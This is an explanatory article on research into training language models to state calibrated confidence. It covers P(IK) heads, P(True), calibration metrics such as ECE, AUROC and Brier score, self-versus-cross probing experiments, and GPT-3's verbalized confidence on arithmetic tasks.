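# Training language models to state their own token probabilities and answer likelihoods

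## What a model could report about its own probabilities

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws the next token from that distribution. The model therefore has a definite likelihood of giving each possible answer to a question, but a person chatting with it doesn't see these numbers. Since 2022, researchers have trained models to report likelihoods of this kind, either through an extra output that gives a single number or in words such as "70% confident".

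Most of this training targets the chance that an answer is correct, rather than the token probabilities themselves. That chance depends on the world as well as on the model. Papers use "confidence" for both, and for a couple of other things.

### From scores to probabilities

Take an invented quiz question that asks for the French city where a certain chemist died. The last layer of the network gives every token a score, called a logit, which can be any real number. The model turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results:

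pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose "Paris" gets a logit of 3.73 and "Lyon" 2.00, while all other tokens score too low to matter. The exponentials are 41.7 and 7.4, so the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.15. Each of these token probabilities is the probability that a particular token comes next, given the text so far. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) compares the next step to a weighted lottery. The program draws a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Before taking the exponentials, the program divides the logits by a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, the draws follow the model's own probabilities, and lower settings favour the most likely tokens.

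The probability of a string is the product of its token probabilities, each conditioned on the earlier tokens. After "Paris", the model might put 0.71 on the token that ends the answer and 0.29 on a comma that leads to "Paris, France". "Paris" as the complete answer then has probability 0.85 × 0.71, or about 0.60. Such products shrink quickly as strings get longer. Keeling and Street give the example of fifty words at 0.8 each, which multiply to about 0.000014. The exact wording of a long sentence is improbable even when the model would never make a different claim, so a low string probability is weak evidence of doubt. Researchers often correct for length by taking the T-th root of the probability of a string of T tokens, which has had some practical success but has little theoretical basis.

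### Four meanings of confidence

A hundred samples at temperature 1 might give "Paris" 60 times, "Paris, France" 25 times and "Lyon" 15 times. The string "Paris" has probability 0.60, and adding the 0.25 for "Paris, France" gives the answer probability, 0.85. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how wordings of one answer, such as "computer" and "PC", split a fixed amount of probability between them.

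A long answer can be worded in too many ways to list, so researchers usually estimate its probability by sampling. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) puts two samples in the same group when each implies the other in the context of the question. In one version of the method, an answer's estimated probability is its group's share of the samples. With 100 samples, an estimate of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.04.

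The first token "Paris" also has probability 0.85 in this example, but only because both wordings start with it. If the 25 longer answers had read "It's Paris", the probability of "Paris" as the first token would have been 0.60, while the answer probability would still have been 0.85.

The success rate is the fraction of sampled answers that are correct, so unlike these other numbers, it depends on the truth. If the chemist died in Paris, the success rate is 0.85, and if the chemist died in Lyon, it is 0.15, although the model is the same in both cases. The chance that one given answer is correct also depends on the truth. If the chemist died in Lyon, that chance is zero for the answer "Paris" and one for each of the fifteen "Lyon" samples.

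| Quantity | If Paris is right | If Lyon is right |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability of "Paris" as the first token | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Probability of the string "Paris" | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Answer probability of Paris | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Success rate on the question | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Chance that the answer "Paris" is correct | 1 | 0 |

The probability that a model gives a particular answer, its success rate on the question, and the probability that the answer is correct can differ widely, even when the model makes few mistakes. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, mention a request for any composite integer from 1 to 100. A model that picks integers from this range uniformly at random gives each one with probability 0.01 and succeeds about 75% of the time. If it answers 51, that answer is certainly correct, since 51 is 3 × 17.

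The choice of training target therefore matters. Researchers can estimate the answer probability by sampling alone, but they need an answer key to measure the success rate. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, notes that a model cannot compute such a target by itself. A model that read its own distribution perfectly would report 0.85 for Paris, which in the Lyon case would be a very poor forecast of correctness. To report 0.15, it would need further information. It might hold a conflicting trace of the right answer, or have learned in training that its answers about obscure chemists are usually wrong.

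Researchers estimate the chance that a model's answer is correct in two main ways. One is stated confidence, a likelihood that the model writes as a number or phrase. The other is P(True), the probability that the model puts on the token "True" when a prompt asks whether a given answer is correct. P(True) is itself a token probability, but it concerns whether the answer is correct rather than how it is worded. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) makes the same distinction. A person who thinks a vaccine will probably work is confident about the vaccine, not about the string "vaccine". A related prediction, P(IK), estimates the model's success rate from the question alone.

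Token probability and answer likelihood are nearly the same in multiple-choice tests where the model answers with only a letter, because one token gives the whole answer and the probability isn't split among paraphrases. Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated in this format, and less so when they had to write out the option in full.

### Scoring a set of predictions

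A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability should be right. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, not of any single prediction. Suppose a model states its confidence in five answers. It gives 0.9 to two answers, and both are right. It gives 0.5 to two others, and one is right. It gives 0.2 to the last, which is wrong. Its overall accuracy is three in five.

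Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

The gaps here are 0.1, 0 and 0.2 in bins of two, two and one, so the ECE is 0.4 / 5 = 0.08. A lower ECE means better calibration.

AUROC measures ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, three correct and two wrong answers make six pairs. If the correct answer has higher confidence in five pairs and ties in one, the AUROC is 5.5 / 6, or about 0.92. Assigning confidence at random would give 0.5 on average.

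The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Here it is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.04) / 5 = 0.112. Again, lower is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one.

Two other sets of reported probabilities for the same five answers show how much the measures can differ. One set gives every answer 0.6, the overall accuracy, and the other halves the model's original numbers.

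| Report | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidences | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.112 |
| Always 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| Original confidences, halved | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.248 |

A model that always states its average accuracy as its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but that confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that a predictor can push expected calibration error (ECE) toward zero this way. ECE can also be worse for exact forecasts than for a constant guess. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give an example in which the true probabilities of events lie anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has an expected ECE that shrinks toward zero as the sample grows, while one who states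 every true probability exactly has an ECE of at least 1/3 if every prediction is distinct and forms its own bin. Each bin then holds a single outcome, which is either 0 or 1 and therefore at least 1/3 away from the prediction.

For anyone who acts on probabilities, how informative they are usually matters more than a small calibration error. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) compares a rain forecaster who always gives the base rate with one who is slightly miscalibrated on some days and otherwise almost perfectly accurate. In every decision problem, the expected payoff from using the second forecaster is at least as high.

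The halved confidences are poorly calibrated, but they rank the answers as well as before, and doubling them would fix the calibration without any new information about the answers. A report that loses calibration on a new task but keeps its AUROC has therefore lost much less than one whose AUROC falls to 0.5.

### A readout or a second predictor

If training makes a model's stated confidence both calibrated and informative, the central question is where that information comes from. Training may have taught the model to report something about itself, such as the spread of its likely answers or whether it retrieved a fact. Or it may have built a second predictor inside the same network that estimates, from the question, how hard questions of that sort tend to be. Kadavath and colleagues raise this worry in a footnote, where they say the model might learn to judge a question's difficulty for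 anyone instead of whether it can answer the question itself.

A predictor can score very well without any knowledge of the model's state. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) lists several shortcuts that make this possible. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, the topic alone predicts many of its errors. The question's format also helps, because a question with two options gives at least an even chance of a right answer and an open question does not. Lin and colleagues add that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, without sharing that person's beliefs. Most real reports probably draw on both the model's state and shortcuts like these, so it is useful to ask how much each contributes.

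Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, distinguish a confidence report that restates the token probabilities behind the answer from one that rests on a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Both would draw on the model's own processing, but only the first would report its token probabilities. Keeling and Street are more sceptical. They argue that even if language models have degrees of belief, current methods of measuring those degrees may not track them.

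### Transfer, comparison and intervention

Three kinds of test bear on the question. The simplest is transfer to new tasks, such as training the report on trivia and then trying it on arithmetic. A predictor that relies on the topics and formats of its training questions should do badly when those change, whereas a readout of the model's state has a better chance of still working. Farquhar and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they trained a simple classifier on a model's internal state to predict correct answers. It did well on familiar kinds of question and worse on others.

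Good transfer does not show that a model is reading its own internal state, because some features, such as long numbers and obscure names, make most questions harder for most models. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained one model to predict the correctness of several others, and it also worked on models outside the training set, whose internal states it could not have been reading. Poor transfer is ambiguous too, because the model may still be reading its internal state but reporting it on the wrong scale, as with the halved confidences above. If accuracy on the new task is about the same as on the old one, always stating the old task's average accuracy will look calibrated, so a fair test includes that constant guess as a baseline.

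The self-versus-cross test checks whether an outsider could make the same report. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) train one model, M1, to predict properties of its own behaviour, and train a second model, M2, on the same facts about M1. If M1 then predicts its own behaviour on unseen cases better than M2 does, it seems to have information that the training examples did not supply. The comparison is fair only if both models see the same outside evidence, as they do in the experiment in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025). Both models should also beat a baseline that always predicts the most common answer. If M1 completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always predicting "even" scores 80%.

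A win for M1 is evidence of privileged access but leaves the mechanism open, as Binder and colleagues say of their definition of introspection. A tie is hard to interpret, partly because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. An outsider that could predict its own success perfectly, and used that as its prediction about the other model, would be right about 80% of the time with no access to the other model. It would always be wrong on the questions where the two disagree, so Ashuach and colleagues also score those questions separately. A difference in strength between the models can also distort the result. If the test shows the answer along with the question, a stronger outsider can win by knowing the right answer, so Xiao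 and colleagues also ran a version without answers. Even without these problems, a tie shows only that the model's state adds nothing an outsider could not work out, and the report might still come from that state.

Researchers can test directly whether a model's report depends on its internal state by altering its activations, the internal numbers that pass from layer to layer, while leaving the visible text unchanged. If the report changes, the model cannot have inferred the change from the text, as *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) notes about its own design. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this property grounding, meaning that the description would have differed if the internal state had been different. Kumaran and colleagues, for example, copy activations from a low-confidence answer into the processing of a high-confidence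 one and check whether the stated confidence falls. They could also decode confidence from places in the network where altering the activations had no effect on the report, so finding information in the network does not show that the report uses it.

An experiment that disturbs only one pathway can give a misleading null result if other pathways carry the same information. A positive result doesn't establish that the model is reporting its own answer probability, because a second predictor also consists of activations, and disturbing it would change the report too. Even a report that changes may not track the state it names. In *Don't Ask* (2026), pushing activations along emotional directions shifted a model's numeric self-ratings as expected, but a rating often tracked the internal signal for a different concept more closely than the signal for its own. To show that a model reports its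 answer probability, an experimenter would have to change that probability and find that the stated number follows it by about the right amount.

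## A trained head that predicts whether the model knows the answer

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added an extra output to a language model and trained that output to predict, from a question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. Most later work builds on this experiment or challenges it. Their models had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and had been trained only to continue text, not to act as assistants. Current models are far stronger, but researchers still dispute what the extra output had learned.

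The team first tried a simpler method that needs no training. The model wrote an answer at temperature 1, and a second prompt showed it that answer and asked whether it was (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gave to "(A)". With no solved examples from the task in the prompt, P(True) was typically near 50% and poorly calibrated, although in the largest model it still separated right answers from wrong ones. Adding twenty examples improved calibration considerably. Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on tasks with short answers.

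P(True) can distinguish between two answers to the same question, but it can only be computed for a proposed answer. It estimates whether that answer is correct, which doesn't depend on the model that proposed it. For example, George Washington was the first US president whichever model names him. P(IK), the predicted probability that "I know" the answer, is about the model itself, because different models can answer different questions.

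### Thirty samples per question

The training questions came from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions with short answers. The model answered each question 30 times at temperature 1. The prompt began with ten other questions and their answers, which kept the format consistent enough for a program to mark the answers by comparing strings. Each answer became a training example that paired the question with the label "I know" if the answer was correct and "I don't know" if it was wrong. A question with 20 correct answers therefore appeared in the training data 30 times, 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know".

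The extra output, called a value head, turns the network's activations into a single logit and then into a probability p. It exists at every token, but Kadavath and colleagues trained and read it only at the last token of the prompt, before any answer. The loss was cross-entropy, which charges −ln p for an "I know" label and −ln(1 − p) for an "I don't know" label. For the question with 20 correct samples, the total is:

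L(p) = −20 ln p − 10 ln(1 − p)

This loss is lowest where 20/p = 10/(1 − p), which gives p = 20/30, or about 0.67. The average loss per label is 0.637 at that value, against 0.693 at p = 0.5 and 0.838 at p = 0.9. The best output is the success rate, even though every label is a yes or no, because cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule. The labels are noisy: a rate of 0.67 estimated from 30 samples has a standard error of about 0.09. The team used unusually large batches of 7,680 examples to compensate.

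Training changed the weights of the whole model as well as the head. The labels describe the model before this training, so the predictor is a modified copy that forecasts how the original would do. The head can't memorise a success rate for a question it has never seen, so it has to give something like the average rate for questions that the network represents in a similar way. Those questions might be similar in topic and wording, or in whether the network has retrieved an answer.

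The head is trained to predict the model's success rate, which is not a token probability and not quite what people mean by knowing. Owain Evans, a co-author of the paper by Lin and colleagues, illustrated this with a model that picks integers at random when asked for a composite number. It would get a P(IK) label of about 0.75 without knowing what a composite number is. A model that knows a hard fact but answers incorrectly one time in four could get the same label.

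The spread of a model's answers is no more reliable as a sign of knowledge. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Kadavath and colleagues found that the entropy of the answers, a measure of how varied they are, predicted success less well as models grew. Larger models often wrote many different programs that all worked.

The team also tried having the model state P(IK) in words. They asked it "With what confidence could you answer this question?" and trained it to reply with 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%. They had hoped that solved examples would help this version on new tasks. Early experiments showed no major gain, so they dropped the approach, though they thought it worth returning to.

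### From trivia to other tasks

On trivia questions held out of training, the 52-billion-parameter head was very well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues then tried it on four other tasks. The arithmetic set runs from one-digit sums to three-digit multiplication. In LAMBADA, the model must supply the missing last word of a story passage, and in the Python task it must write the body of a function that passes tests. GSM8K consists of school word problems. They also trained a second head on everything except GSM8K. To compute the AUROC, they counted a question as known if the model's success rate on it was above 0.5.

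| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The head trained on trivia ranked arithmetic problems better than it ranked trivia, but a predictor that responded only to the length of the numbers would also rank these problems well, since they include both "4 plus 9" and "622 * 363 - 596". On the other three tasks, the head's ranking was only modestly better than chance. Larger models generally transferred better than smaller ones.

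The head was poorly calibrated on the new tasks, and mostly underconfident. In arithmetic, the problem was mainly the scale of its confidences, as in the five-answer example where they were halved. Adding arithmetic to the training data barely changed the AUROC, which was already high, but cut the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.042. The head did worse on LAMBADA, where it gave nearly every passage a low confidence. Its Brier score there was 0.431, well above the 0.25 that a constant answer of 0.5 would get. Its ranking was also weak, so rescaling the confidences would not have fixed the problem.

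GSM8K is the fairest test of what wider training adds, since neither head had trained on it. The AUROC rose from 0.624 to 0.752, so some of what the second head learned carried over to an unfamiliar kind of problem, although arithmetic is fairly similar to word problems. Calibration still didn't transfer, as the first head was mostly underconfident on GSM8K and the second was overconfident. The Brier scores for this task aren't very informative, because the model failed most of the problems and any predictor that gave low probabilities would score well.

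### Articles and hints

P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt, although the training questions came without source material. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when Kadavath and colleagues put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Across TriviaQA, supplying the relevant article raised the average P(IK), and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

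For GSM8K, they supplied part or all of a worked solution as a hint. P(IK) generally rose as the hint got longer, and more steadily for the head trained on four tasks than for the one trained on trivia. They also tested bad hints, taken from the model's own reasoning in attempts that ended in a wrong answer. These produced lower scores than good hints but still partly misled the head. Hints written for a different problem lowered P(IK).

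The score moved in the right direction while the question stayed the same, so the head must have learned more than which topics and phrasings go with failure. But an outside reader who was given the article would also rate the rodeo question as easy. These tests rule out a fixed difficulty score for each question, but the head may still be judging how hard the whole prompt would be for anyone.

### Difficulty for one model or for all

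Kadavath and colleagues tested the concern from their footnote, that P(IK) might measure a question's general difficulty rather than the model's self-knowledge. An AUROC of 0.864 on trivia is consistent with either explanation, because models tend to fail on the same questions. Distinguishing the two requires questions that some models answer correctly and others don't.

They therefore used two models with 12 billion parameters and identical architecture but different training text. Model A was trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and model B on a single copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They then trained each model to predict its own success on TriviaQA. In the test set, A correctly answered 650 questions that B got wrong, and B correctly answered 826 that A got wrong.

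| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Average P(IK) from A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Average P(IK) from B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher scores to the questions that it alone could answer, by 0.055 for A and 0.068 for B. These differences are in the right direction but small, and each model's average score was below one half even on the questions that it alone could answer.

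Another possible explanation for the result involves no access to internal states. Each model had trained on a long record of its own successes and failures. If A was good at geography, its head would learn from those labels to score geography questions highly, and so would any other network trained on them.

In the second experiment, Kadavath and colleagues varied the labels and the network independently. They trained both A and B on A's record and, separately, on B's. This is an early form of the self-versus-cross test.

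| | Predicting A's success (AUROC / Brier) | Predicting B's success (AUROC / Brier) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from A | 0.8633 / 0.1491 | 0.8460 / 0.1582 |
| Starting from B | 0.8631 / 0.1497 | 0.8717 / 0.1443 |

B predicted its own success better than A predicted B's, by 0.026 in AUROC. Predictions of A's success were equally good whether training started from A or B. The team called the results mixed but encouraging, and found similar results on just the questions where the two models differed.

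One possible explanation for the difference between the two columns is that B is the better starting point for any prediction of this kind. Let s be the advantage of starting from the model under test, and b the general advantage of B. Then s − b = 0.0002 and s + b = 0.0257, so each is about 0.013. If so, A also has private information, but B's general advantage hides it. However, any four numbers can be split this way, so the calculation doesn't test the explanation. The figures also come from only one pair of models and have no error bars.

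The outsider achieved at least 93% of the model's own gain in AUROC over the chance level of 0.5. A different network could therefore learn from the same labels nearly everything that P(IK) predicted on trivia. This comparison may understate the role of information specific to the model, since both models had trained on the same high-quality dataset and had probably memorized many of the same facts. Even so, the 2022 evidence supports only a small contribution from such information.

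### The crossed test on newer models

Later researchers have mostly kept the model's weights fixed and trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations the model produces when it finishes reading the question. Any information the probe uses was therefore already in those activations.

Ashuach and colleagues ran a modern version of the crossed experiment with three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. They trained probes to predict one model's correctness from either its own activations or those of another model reading the same question. On full test sets, the probes for Llama and Qwen did no better with the model's own activations than with another model's. The probes for Gemma did slightly better with its own activations on factual questions, but Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two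 models' correctness. B may have been in a similar position in 2022.

On factual questions where two models disagreed, a model's own activations gave the better prediction in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but they gave no advantage in mathematics. The factual advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew from around layers 10 to 15 onward. Ashuach and colleagues take this as a sign of memory retrieval, which differs from model to model, whereas they attribute the difficulty of a mathematics problem to structure that any model can detect.

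The effect is small. When the researchers added a fourth model, with 32 billion parameters, the advantage on these factual questions, averaged over layers, ranged from zero to 0.034 in AUROC. The largest gap was Gemma's on TriviaQA. The published figures imply that its own probe scored about 0.53 there, which barely separates right answers from wrong ones, against about 0.50 for the best outside model. Scoring only these questions also puts an outside model at a disadvantage if its activations carry information about whether it answered correctly itself. That disadvantage applies equally in mathematics, where no gap appeared, so it probably doesn't explain the whole factual result.

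### Human difficulty and the model's own

If a head learns how hard a question is in general, its scores should track how hard people find the question. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, tested this on about 4,000 competition mathematics problems with difficulty scores based on secondary-school students' results. They trained one set of probes to predict those scores and another to predict the model's own success rate, both from activations before the model had written anything.

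The probes predicted human difficulty better than they predicted the models' success. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the students' scores, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the models' success rates. The activations therefore clearly contain information about general difficulty, which a trained head could use. They also contain other information, since for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the probes trained on its own results predicted its failures better than the human scores did at every level of reasoning effort.

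Prediction became harder as the model reasoned for longer. Lugoloobi and colleagues scored GPT-OSS-20B on a mix of mathematics tests by the majority vote of five answers. Moving from low to high reasoning effort raised the model's accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. At high effort, a non-linear probe recovered most of that loss, with an AUROC of 0.76. On the competition problems, though, a non-linear probe for the success rate did worse than the linear one.

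Part of the decline may be statistical, since a model that solves nearly everything leaves few failures to learn from. Longer reasoning should also make prediction harder. The models of 2022 answered a trivia question in a few words, so they had done most of the relevant computation by the end of the question. A reasoning model may still write thousands of tokens after that point, and a prediction from the question alone has to forecast the outcome of that reasoning.

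### How far the question itself goes

A predictor can do well without using any language model's activations. Seo and colleagues used a text embedder, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers summarising its meaning, with only 22.7 million parameters and so little room to store facts. They trained a classifier to predict from these embeddings whether an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model would answer correctly, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets. A predictor that Xiao and colleagues trained across several model families relies on similar patterns in the text.

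On ParaRel, a dataset that tests simple facts about named things, the embedder alone scored 0.826 and a probe on Llama's own activations scored 0.888. When Seo and colleagues regrouped the questions so that the training and test sets shared no subject areas, the embedder fell to 0.576 and the probe to 0.703. Much of the probe's original score therefore came from information about the question's topic, but its lead over the embedder doubled from 0.06 to 0.13. That lead is only a rough measure of self-knowledge, because the contributions of the question and the model may not simply add together.

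Results on transfer between datasets are similar. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) studied six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. To build a simple probe, they averaged the activations over questions the model answered correctly and subtracted the average over questions it got wrong. They then scored each new question by how far its activations lay along the resulting direction. They trained the probe on TriviaQA and compared it with a classifier that was given only an embedding of the text.

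| Test set | Probe on activations (AUROC) | Text-only classifier (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On TriviaQA, the text-only classifier beat the activation-based one for five of the six models. Its best score, 0.85, is close to the 0.864 of the 2022 head, although the models being predicted were different. On new factual topics, the activation-based classifier did better. The text cues that worked for trivia lost most of their predictive value, while the activations kept theirs. This is better evidence that the activations contain information about the model than a high score on familiar questions, though another model's activations might transfer just as well.

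The probes also repeated a pattern from 2022, carrying over from trivia to simple arithmetic but largely failing on word problems (GSM8K). Training on about 2,560 trivia questions worked as well as training on the full set, and results on GSM8K stayed near chance at every training size. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained probes on their narrower datasets, which produced mostly unrelated directions. Some had evidently learned cues specific to one kind of question. The direction from TriviaQA was the most general, probably because trivia covers so many topics. Questions that the model answered with "I don't know" also fell at the lowest end of this direction, although training had not treated that reply as a special case.

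Even an accurate prediction from the question alone gives every answer to that question the same number, so it cannot show which of two conflicting samples is right. For this reason, some researchers now use the probability that the model knows the answer as a control. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) uses "P(IK)" to mean the measured success rate, estimated from 20 samples at temperature 1, rather than a prediction of it. The paper includes this rate in regressions to check whether activations just after an answer carry information beyond how well the model generally does on that question.

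A probe's predictions can still reflect the question after the model has started to write its answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examines Ouro, a model that runs its text through the same layers several times. One probe was trained to predict which multiple-choice option an answer would end in. On 155 wrong answers, it predicted the correct option 69.7% of the time and the option the model gave only 17.4% of the time. When two answers to the same question ended in different options, the probe matched each answer's own option 54% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Its predictions mostly reflected which option the question called for and hardly depended on the particular answer.

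### Back to words

Anthropic's researchers dropped the version of P(IK) that the model states in words, but later work has used a simpler form of it. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained models to say Yes or No when asked whether they know the answer to a question. The model answers the question in a separate conversation, so it can't inspect its answer before judging.

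Their method makes many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scores each copy, and moves the weights toward the changes that scored well, which avoids the usual gradient calculations. A copy earns 2 points for a correct answer with a Yes, 1 for any answer with a No, and none for a wrong answer with a Yes. If the reward depended only on whether the Yes or No matched the answer's correctness, a model could score perfectly by answering everything wrongly and always saying No.

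Simple agreement is a poor measure for another reason. Gemini 3 Flash, which answered 92.7% of the trivia questions correctly, gave a matching Yes or No 90.7% of the time. It would have done better by saying Yes to everything. Park and colleagues therefore used a measure from psychology called d′, which compares how often the model says Yes when its answer is right (the hit rate) with how often it says Yes when its answer is wrong (the false alarm rate):

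d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, and a model that says Yes equally often to questions it gets right and wrong scores zero. For a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, d′ rose from 0.29 to 1.02. The published rates imply that the model said Yes to 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong before training, and to 71% and 31% afterwards. Its accuracy also rose from 36% to 51%, so the training changed its answers as well as its self-assessment. The other four open models that were trained ended between 0.89 and 0.94, close to GPT 5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95), which had not received this training.

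To check that the models weren't just saying Yes to familiar-sounding questions, Park and colleagues taught a model invented facts before training its self-judgements on real trivia. Its self-judgements on the invented facts improved too, although it hadn't been trained to judge those. The gains also carried over to other datasets and languages. This transfer is wider than the trivia-trained head achieved in 2022, but it stays within factual recall, where the newer probes also transfer. Because a Yes alone doesn't show how sure the model is, the team also computed a confidence score from the two token probabilities, P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). The score's AUROC rose after training in all three sizes of Qwen.

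## GPT-3 taught to state its confidence in arithmetic

In 2022, Lin and colleagues taught GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further on examples of one task) until it followed each answer with a confidence such as "61%". Current models answer these questions easily, so the scores are now only of historical interest, but the argument over what GPT-3 had learned still applies to newer models.

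In the abstract of their preprint, Lin and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no one had previously shown a model expressing calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in natural language. The journal version's abstract omits this claim. Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2022) had come close in *Reducing Conversational Agents’ Overconfidence Through Linguistic Calibration*. Their chatbot answered 4.8% of trivia questions correctly but sounded confident on 29% of them. They trained a separate classifier on the chatbot's activations to predict whether an answer was correct, and a fine-tuned version of the chatbot then reworded the answer with matching confidence or doubt. Their experiments suggested that the question alone was enough for good predictions. Anyone can inspect that classifier separately, but GPT-3 had to produce both the answer and the confidence, so it is harder to say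 where its confidence came from.

### Twenty-one kinds of sum

Lin and colleagues built CalibratedMath, a test with 21 types of arithmetic task. A program generates the questions. Most tasks have several levels of difficulty, depending on how many digits the numbers have and how they are written ("1000" or "1,000"). Each level of a task is a sub-task.

| Group | Task types | Sub-tasks | Example |
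|---|---|---|---|
| Add-subtract | 7 | 109 | What comes next: 4, 14, 24, 34? |
| Multiply-divide | 8 | 71 | What is the remainder when 515 is divided by 8? |
| Multi-answer | 6 | 16 | Name any prime number smaller than 100 |

GPT-3 answered each question once, without seeing solved examples, choosing the most probable token at each step. The team kept these answers fixed and scored only the confidence in them. They tried smaller models, but these answered so few questions correctly that stating 0% every time would have looked reasonably calibrated.

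The main experiment trained GPT-3 on the add-subtract group and tested it on the other two. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% across the add-subtract sub-tasks and 65% across the multi-answer ones, so to be calibrated on the multi-answer group, it had to state much higher confidence on average than it had in training. Multiplication and division were harder than the training questions.

### Three sources of a probability

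Lin and colleagues compared GPT-3's stated confidence with two probabilities taken from its output. One of these, the answer logit, is the normalised probability that GPT-3 assigns to the tokens of its answer, and it needs no training. Like any string probability, it can be low for a correct answer when many other answers are also correct, for example when the question asks for any number smaller than 621.

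The indirect logit is a form of P(True). Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the model to produce it, using labels for whether each answer was correct.

Stated confidence has practical advantages over both. It works for systems that don't provide usable token probabilities, such as those that call outside tools, and a person can ask for it in ordinary language.

### One label for a whole category

To make the training labels for stated confidence, Lin and colleagues drew 100 random questions from each add-subtract sub-task and used the percentage GPT-3 got right as the label for all 100 answers. If GPT-3 solved 61 out of 100 subtractions of a certain size, every answer was labeled "61%", including the 39 wrong ones. They acknowledge that an easy question in a hard category therefore gets a low label. Their example is "10 × 10 = 100", which could get a low label because GPT-3 got most two-digit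 multipl
ications wrong.

This target is GPT-3's average accuracy on a category of questions, rather than a token probability or a success rate on a single question. Lin and colleagues call it a "proxy objective" in slides for a talk.

A model could match these labels perfectly by identifying the sub-task and stating its memorised average accuracy. It would give every answer in a sub-task the same confidence, so its AUROC within that sub-task would be 0.5. If the accuracy on the sub-task is a, the model's expected squared error is a(1 − a). Suppose GPT-3 answers two questions from a sub-task and gets one right. Both labels are 50%, which gives a squared error of 0.25. A model that stated 100% for the right answer and 0% for the wrong one would have zero error, but training would penalise it for missing the labels.

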